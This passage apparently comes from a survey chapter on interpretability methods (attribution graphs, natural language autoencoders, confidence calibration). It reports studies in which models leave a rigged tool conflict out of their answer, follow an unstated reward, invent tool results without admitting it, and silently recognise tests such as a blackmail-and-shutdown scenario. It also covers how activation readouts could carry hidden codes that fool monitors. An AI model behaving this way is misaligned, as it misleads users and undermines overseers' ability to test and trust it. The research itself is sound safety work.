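The addition result does not depend heavily on who is right, because the two kinds of unit lead to much the same explanation. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already studied addition through neurons and found a "bag of heuristics", in which rough sizes and remainders together determine the answer.

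Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a problem for both. He trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. Setting a feature to its negative value may therefore do more than remove the concept on its label. Hewitt searched for a direction with this property, so his experiment doesn't show that the addition features behave the same way. But it is a reason to test several strengths before trusting a label, and the unexpected 91 might be a small instance of the problem.

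Two interpretability teams have since scaled back the ambition behind the graphs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from complete reverse-engineering. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with this sum.

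### Reasoning or only computation

If "real reasoning" means the causal process that produced an output, the two paths partly explain it. Many people use "reasoning" more narrowly, for steps that support a conclusion as well as cause it. A pocket calculator also reaches 95 by a causal process, and an engineer could trace its circuits and predict the effect of cutting a wire, but few people would say the calculator had reasoned.

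Successfully predicting the effect of an intervention cannot show whether the model is reasoning or only computing. The model's steps have meanings that bear on one another. For example, one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 is a good reason to expect a final 5, and the researchers could use these meanings to predict the effect of a change. But the same is true of the calculator, whose circuits represent digits and combine them correctly.

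A stricter test is whether the system can treat a step as a reason, by citing it, checking it, or giving it up when someone shows that it is wrong. When asked, Claude 3.5 Haiku cited a different method from the one it had used, so "computation" is the safer word on this evidence. The test is demanding, though, since even a person who simply remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 would not meet it until someone asked her to prove it.

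The distinction matters less for checking a stated reason. The shop could find out whether the sale label caused the kettle refusal without deciding whether the agent had regarded the sale as a reason or had only learned to associate sales with refusals. Someone would need to know which it was to predict how the agent would respond to an argument about the shop's policy.

Successful interventions don't single out one description of how the model adds, either. Ameisen and colleagues compare their graph with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who describe addition in language models as a "Clock" algorithm. It calculates separately with remainders, such as those left after dividing by 10 or 100, much as a clock hand returns to its starting point. The features in the graph look like coarse and fine versions of the same method. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth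 among the field's open problems. In this case, a lookup table, a bag of heuristics and a set of clocks may all be fair descriptions of how a network adds, and none of them includes carrying a one.

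## A rigged calculator: turning activations into readable text

An attribution graph covers a single prompt and takes a trained researcher to interpret. A newer method turns an activation into English that anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to another arithmetic problem. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions told it to report results accurately, but also said that users could not see the tool's output.

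### What each kind of evidence contributed

| Evidence | What it contained | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The tool returned 492 | The model received a result that differed from its answer |
| Final answer | 491, with no mention of 492 | The number was right, but the report left out the conflict |
| Text readouts | Signs of an early result of 491; deception only at the answer itself | A hypothesis about how the model reached 491 |
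| Attribution graph | Features for "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" | Support for part of that hypothesis from a separate method |

At least two processes would produce the same log and answer. The model might have worked out 491 while reading the problem and then used that instead of the tool's result. Or it might have planned to hide the tool's result from the user.

The readouts, the texts the new method produces, favoured the early calculation. References to deception and an incorrect result appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

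They then made an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the answer, but the early result contributed more. This supports the claim about the calculation but has little bearing on deception, because a model deliberately hiding the conflict could have used the same early result. The graph also only estimates effects, so a more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and check whether the model then answers 492.

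### From an activation to text and back

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a short list of feature strengths and then rebuilds the activation from the list. A natural language autoencoder uses a passage of English in place of the list. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbaliser turns an activation into text. The software inserts the activation into a fixed prompt, at a point where the model would normally receive the numbers for a token, and the verbaliser writes a description of it.
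- The activation reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. After it has read the description, a learned calculation converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, then

e = V(h)

ĥ = R(e)

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

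where e is the text and ĥ the reconstruction. The usual measure of success compares this loss with that of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the average activation leaves an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions leave 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text didn't help.

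Training can't start from plain copies, because a verbaliser that has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists the features of each passage that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

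After that, the two models train together. Each step adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is separate words, and the error can't pass back through them as it does through a network's layers. Its reward is the negative of the reconstruction error. In the version for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation. If four texts lead to errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20, the average is 0.15, so training makes the text with an error of 0.10 more likely and the one with 0.20 less likely. By the end of training, the fraction has risen to between 0.6 and 0.8.

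The loss doesn't require the text to be true or readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the writing style it learned in the warm start. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

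The method takes a lot of computation. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the readout of a single activation can be about 500 tokens long. Auditors therefore have to choose which positions to read. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing, using 4.7 million readouts. Simple features of the chat's layout, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply, usually predicted useful positions better than measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, reading only the best 5 per cent of positions achieved 95.8 per cent of the success rate of reading them all.

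### Invented details

Readouts often contain confabulations, here meaning fluent statements with no basis in the activation or the text behind it. One readout for a couplet about a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check the readouts' claims about the input text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics such as names and quotations, and most false claims were related to the text's subject. A claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

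The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore read the texts for recurring themes and treat these themes as hypotheses to check by other means. Readers can check a claimed quotation against the prompt, but they have no text to check for a claim that the model suspects a trap. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may also infer things that the activation does not contain.

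### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Developers test models in invented situations and hope the models would behave the same way in real ones. They have less reason to expect this if a model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may write that it suspects a test, or it may recognise one without saying so.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the readouts of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

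Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the readouts changed accordingly. They took readouts at 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the model as aware in that transcript if a language-model grader found signs of awareness in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader in 97 per cent of cases.

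| Change | Expected effect on the readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests; 4% (2 of 50) in internal coding sessions |
| Steer towards or away from awareness | Higher or lower to match | Moved as expected in all 6 tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower in all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

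In 7 of those 10 tests, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the readouts had picked up the topic rather than a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, gives some of the individual rates: 16 per cent in a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai.

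These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each readout had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, sampling 50 per transcript would still flag about 5 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare tests with one another, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the readouts than in the model's own writing. The readouts covered only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the suspicion was missing even from readouts right next to where the model wrote it down. Since readouts can miss a suspicion that the model is writing down, the lack of any reference to deception before the answer in the calculator case is only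 modest evidence that there was no plan.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reports a larger count. An automated auditor put the model through many invented scenarios, and just before each of the model's turns, the researchers took a readout at the colon after "Assistant". They removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing.

| Reading | Share of turns in the audit |
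|---|---|
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Aware, in most cases without saying so | 7.6% |

Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, or roughly 0.3 per cent, showed signs of awareness. The gap is large, but the two sets also differ in subject matter. Many of the audit scenarios involved shutdown, crime or other high stakes, and Anthropic notes that false readings might be more common in real conversations about such matters.

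Anthropic also tried a probe, a simple formula that scores an activation by how far it points in a chosen direction. The researchers found the direction by comparing prompts that described a situation as a test with prompts that did not. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the readouts. The two methods clearly agreed on some transcripts, including one in which the model refused to help someone buy enriched uranium, but they should have agreed much more often if both measured the same state well.

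Whatever the state is, it has some effect on behaviour. When the researchers suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the model wrote about tests less often and cooperated somewhat more with misuse. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Anthropic again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in its system card for the later model Mythos 5, and says the model does not always put this awareness into words.

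### Identifying a state without describing it

The three changes show that the readings track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the readings could be tracking signs that the prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark, rather than any belief the model has about being tested. Rewriting a chemistry question as a casual message from someone in a laboratory would weaken all of these at once.

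Their main objection to reconstruction as a test of explanations is that the text has to identify the activation but doesn't have to say correctly what it does. They imagine a readout that combines a list of words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with a claim about its purpose, that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. In that case, deleting the claim would not change the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

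Similarly, a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up and still be wrong about what he did that night.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat reconstruction as proof and support each case with another method. But they argue that this advice is easiest to follow where it matters least. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme or a sum by steering the model. For hidden objectives and strategic deception, which are the main reason for building such tools, there may be nothing to check against. They propose three conditions:

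- A test that could prove the readout wrong should check at least a sample of its claims about what a state does.
- The readout should list those claims separately from the words that merely identify the state.
- Auditors should report how often the checkable claims are false, and assume that the uncheckable ones are false at least as often.

An explanation can score well and still be wrong, and this argument would hold even if most explanations were correct. Experiments are needed to find out how often they are wrong.

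### Tests of individual claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the claims in readouts from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The test changes one claim to a false alternative and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

Δ(c) = r(e) − r(e with claim c changed)

Here r is the reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If changing a king's name in the text lowers r from 0.84 to 0.83, the reconstruction hardly depended on that name.

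The readouts had an overall reconstruction score of 0.84, but when Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in them, only 2.1 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and only 4.2 per cent lowered it by more than 0.02. These figures are lower bounds, because the score is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the main test had the same miss rate, the true share would be nearer 7 or 8 per cent. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to reflect the gist of the passage rather than its particular facts. Many of those facts were probably missing from the activation.

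Dingeto also built small artificial settings where the content of every activation was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction still depended on. An independently trained reconstructor mostly failed to use that wording, though it still used the true claims. The paraphrasing tests showed little sign of such codes in Anthropic's much larger models, but those tests were run on whole readouts rather than single claims.

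As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen content stays easy for a probe to read. In a small language model trained this way, a probe ranked true claims above false ones about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the training. The method works only for content chosen in advance, and it does not show that the model uses what it stores.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. Let σ be a rule that consistently swaps some words for others, and let σ⁻¹ undo it. If the verbaliser applies σ and the reconstructor begins with σ⁻¹, then

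R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so the score stays exactly the same. If σ swaps "rewarded" and "penalised", however, a person reading the text would get the opposite meaning. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely in practice, but the reconstruction score would not reveal one.

Denamganaï then measured what readers can learn from actual readouts. A language model saw a readout and ranked a list of short accounts of a conversation. One account was true, and the others differed from it in one or two claims. The gain is the improvement in ranking score over an unrelated readout, as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, if a perfect score is 1 and the model scores 0.56 with an unrelated readout and 0.615 with the right one, the gain is 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12 per cent.

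| What the language model read | Gain for Qwen2.5-7B | Gain for Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The readout | 12% | About 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |

It was much easier to tell which conversation a readout belonged to than to use the readout to separate true statements about that conversation from false ones. For Qwen, the gains on identifying the conversation were 58 to 74 per cent. This is close to what Šekrst and Geld predicted. However, the experiment used a single activation near the end of each conversation, which may not hold every detail.

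Other ways of reading activations did no better at separating true accounts from false ones. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. When an oracle's text replaced the readout, the gain for Gemma was 19 per cent. Denamganaï gave the oracle only a general request to describe the text, and mostly used a layer it had not been trained on, so it might do better with specific questions.

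Specific questions can suggest their own answers, as when someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. They give more weight to themes that appear in a readout without prompting.

### Evidence from steering and other methods

The best reply to these critics is to change the readout and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Readouts at the end of that line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the readout to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

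Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. In about half of the attempts, the second line then ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not introduce the word "odd". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more common, and did so more than a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

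These results show that the reconstructor can turn a change of meaning into a change of behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction that even numbers lose points. The model would then respond to it whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Adding the same vector at a token whose readout doesn't mention the reward could help narrow this down. If the effect were just as large there, the experiment would provide little evidence about the original readout.

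A readout is more credible when unrelated evidence agrees with it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the readouts referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

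Torrielli and colleagues also rule out the possibility that the verbaliser only guesses from the surrounding text. They used copies of the same model that had been trained separately to hide different secret words, and gave them identical prompts containing none of the words. The readouts contained a copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

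Readouts are much worse at showing whether something caused an answer. Denamganaï ran a version of the hint test in which the models answered without written reasoning. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, but the readouts contained no mention of the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a similar test for the small model Qwen3-8B. They marked the correct answers to 30 questions with a black square, then put the square beside a wrong answer to the 31st. Another model had to judge from a readout of Qwen's activations whether the square had caused Qwen's mistake. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 steps raised the score. The activations may hold little information about what Qwen would have done without the square, though Denamganaï's probe suggests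 that they sometimes hold more than the readouts convey.

The readouts did help on other tasks. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B predicted a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book better from readouts of its own activations than from the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing also substantially reduced false claims by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the readouts became vague.

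Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer rose early in training, then fell while the reconstructions continued to improve. A developer who used reconstruction alone to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with a less useful tool.

In another test, similar to the rigged calculator, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that depended on a broken tool, and kept the cases where the model invented a result and did not admit it. Some readouts from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Before relying on such a phrase, an auditor would need to know how often it appears when the tool works and the model reports a real result.

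## Stated confidence compared with the signal inside the model

A model's stated confidence is easier to check than most of its reports about internal states, which have no known correct answer unless researchers first plant a state in the model. When the shop's agent says it is 95 per cent sure that refusing the kettle refund was right, the staff can collect many decisions with the same figure and count how many were correct. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also compare the figure with what the network computes about its chances of being right.

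### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is calibrated but doesn't discriminate, because he gives the same forecast on wet and dry days.

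The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence. The Brier score works on individual answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use both:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_j (c_j − z_j)²

N is the total number of answers. For bin b, n_b is the number of answers, acc(b) is the share that are right, and conf(b) is the average stated confidence. For answer j, c_j is the stated confidence, and z_j is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

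Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A's stated confidence is 0.9 for five answers and 0.6 for the other five. Model B's is 0.6 for all ten.

| Group of answers | Stated confidence | Right | Gap between accuracy and confidence | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, five answers | 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| Model A, five answers | 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |
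| Model B, ten answers | 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 |

Model A's ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and its Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40)/10 = 0.225. Model B's ECE is 0, and its Brier score is 0.24. Model B's stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model A is overconfident, but the answers it gives with higher confidence are right twice as often as the rest. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is slightly better for Model A.

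Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 17/24, or about 0.71, while Model B scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

Training can produce something like Model B. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with the reward z − (c − z)², which gives credit for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not improve. When the trained model moved from one set of mathematics problems to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1 per cent but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 per cent. Part of the problem was that the model rarely stated low confidence before training, so the reward had few such responses to reinforce. Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning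 models gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses.

Ten answers are far too few to assess calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gave five answers at 90 per cent confidence would still get at least one wrong about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so Model A's apparent overconfidence could be bad luck.

### Two directions in the activations

A miscalibrated model may lack information about how likely it is to be right, or it may have that information and not use it when stating its confidence. The idea that models have such information goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in the activations of three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used questions from MATH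 (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam subjects), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

To find out how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, they had it try 50 times and took the share of right answers. They also recorded its activation at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The prompt did not mention confidence. They then fitted a probe to predict accuracy from the activation:

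predicted accuracy = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w a list of weights and b a constant. The list w defines a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the predicted accuracy. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that the probe doesn't just memorise its training questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position along this direction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy when the questions were grouped into bins.

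Miao and Ungar measured stated confidence with another prompt, which asked the model not to solve the problem but to rate its chance of solving it. A second probe predicted this rating from the model's activations on that prompt. On new questions, the accuracy probe accounted for at best 55 per cent of the variation in its target, and the confidence probe for 85 per cent.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

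cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Between the accuracy and confidence directions, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Moving an activation ten units along the confidence direction would shift it by less than half a unit along the accuracy direction. The two are almost as unrelated as random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space, which typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. They should largely coincide if the model's stated confidence were simply a readout of the accuracy signal.

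However, directions at right angles can still carry related information. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Miao and Ungar therefore compared larger sets of directions. The strongest correlation between the two sets was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its predictive power. Stated confidence seems to depend very little on the accuracy signal, though the two are not completely independent. Miao and Ungar report the same separation in all three models, but the detailed layer-by-layer results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

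The relationship also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between average activations, for example between questions with high and low accuracy. The cosine between the directions rose as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem registers as confidence. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not written any of its solution when it gave the rating. The reversal must come from the different request, or from computation the network does before it writes.

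### Steering one signal to match the other

A probe can find a pattern that has no effect on the output, so Miao and Ungar also intervened on the model's activations with a steering vector. To build it, they added one of ten notes, or no note, to the confidence prompt so that the model would state very different figures for the same question. For each question, they took the average activation when the model stated a figure above 75 per cent and subtracted the average when it stated one below 25 per cent. The steering vector is the mean of these differences over all questions.

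During generation they rescaled this vector to the typical size of an activation at that layer, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to the activations. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on MATH was 23.1 per cent with α at −0.75, 64.7 per cent at 0 and 99.0 per cent at 0.75. A vector built from MATH alone also shifted stated confidence on the other datasets, though Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose only from 58.3 to 68.8 per cent over the same range.

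The vector clearly controls the stated figure, but it may not represent an assessment. Each comparison is within a single question, which cancels out the question's difficulty but not the effect of the notes. Several notes specified which figures to give, such as below 20 for most problems, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to state low or high figures.

To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar set the strength separately for each question:

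1. The accuracy probe reads the activation and predicts the chance of a right answer, say 40 per cent. A correction fitted on other questions adjusts the prediction.
2. A curve from the same kind of questions shows the average stated confidence at each steering strength. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the average was 48.6 per cent at −0.25 and 35.7 per cent at −0.50, so a target of 40 needs a strength of about −0.42.
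3. The model rates its confidence with that amount of steering.

They tested the procedure on MATH. The table multiplies both measures by 100.

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Improvement | Brier score, unsteered | Brier score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times | 16.7 | 3.5 |

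Miao and Ungar summarise the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) as four to seven times, but their figures range from 3.4 to 10.6 times. The improvement is large either way. However, the test was easier than it may seem because it compared the average of 50 confidence ratings with the share of right answers in 50 separate attempts. If a model solves a problem half the time, an average rating of 50 per cent gets a perfect score, even though it doesn't distinguish the successful attempts from the failures.

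The better figures also come from the probe, since steering makes the model write roughly the probe's number. A developer could show users that number directly. The experiment shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that another direction controls the stated figure, but it does not show that the model has become better at assessing itself.

Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is a failure to read out a signal and "not a knowledge deficit". Their evidence fits the first claim well. It is harder to show that the signal reflects knowledge, because the probe might rely on signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic or length, that an outsider could also use. Comparing the probe with a predictor that sees only the question's text would help test this. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers would have to change the signal and look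 for an effect on, say, how often the model declines to answer. Miao and Ungar steered only the confidence direction. Their models were small, and they used only questions with checkable answers.

### Asking, token probabilities and repeated samples

Most users can't fit a probe, but there are three simpler ways to get a confidence figure.

| Method | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
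| Asking | The model writes a figure or a phrase such as "fairly sure" | One reply |
| Token probabilities | For a multiple-choice question, the chosen letter's probability is divided by the total for all the options | Access to the probabilities the model computes |
| Agreement | The share of repeated samples that give the most common answer | Several replies to the same question |

Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.08, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.08, and other tokens have the remaining 0.20. The second method divides B's 0.48 by the letters' total of 0.80, which gives a confidence of 0.6. If the model chooses B in seven of ten samples, agreement between samples gives a confidence of 0.7.

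*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on eight classification tasks, using 30 models from three families. Averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, the two measures had a correlation of 0.48. For individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. A model that states higher confidence on a whole task may therefore also have higher token probabilities on that task, but its stated confidence is a weak predictor of its token probability on a particular question. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt changed the stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities.

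Token probabilities can also be miscalibrated, so comparing them with a model's stated confidence doesn't show which is more accurate. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) checked different measures of confidence against the correct answers. They gave 23 versions of open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, verbal hedges and stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of five when stating percentages. Some also stated confidence below 25 per cent on questions with four options, although a random guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right.

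Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of probabilities each hedging phrase suggested. The ranges averaged more than 20 percentage points wide, so a reader can't infer a precise probability from "fairly sure".

The advantage of token probabilities disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. In a smaller check on such questions, the ECE was 0.537 for token probabilities and 0.490 for hedges, both very poor. When an answer can take many forms, the probability of its words depends partly on how it is phrased. A model that is certain of a price might divide its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10". Miao and Ungar found something similar on MATH, where the three models' token probabilities had an ECE of 68 to 75 on a 100-point scale, much worse than the confidence they stated.

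The two studies have conflicting results on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse calibrated in instruction-tuned models, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191 for the untuned versions. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning consistently improved calibration. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave the untuned models two worked examples of the answer format, which could have helped them follow it. Terranova and colleagues attribute the benefit of tuning to better instruction-following, and their prompt for percentages showed only a blank form. Neither result can safely be applied to another model without testing that model.

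Agreement among samples can lead a user to trust a wrong answer when a model makes the same mistake every time. In one example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a very small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, while the model's activation lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. The small model Gemma 3 4B got 57.2 per cent of them right but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 per cent of the time.

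| Source of the confidence figure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |
| Stated confidence after extra training | 0.774 |

This agrees with Miao and Ungar's finding that the activations contain more information about accuracy than the model's stated confidence does. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for repeated samples, but that method counts how many of ten samples are correct, so it needs the answer key. A user who can only count how many answers match each other should not expect a result close to 0.999.

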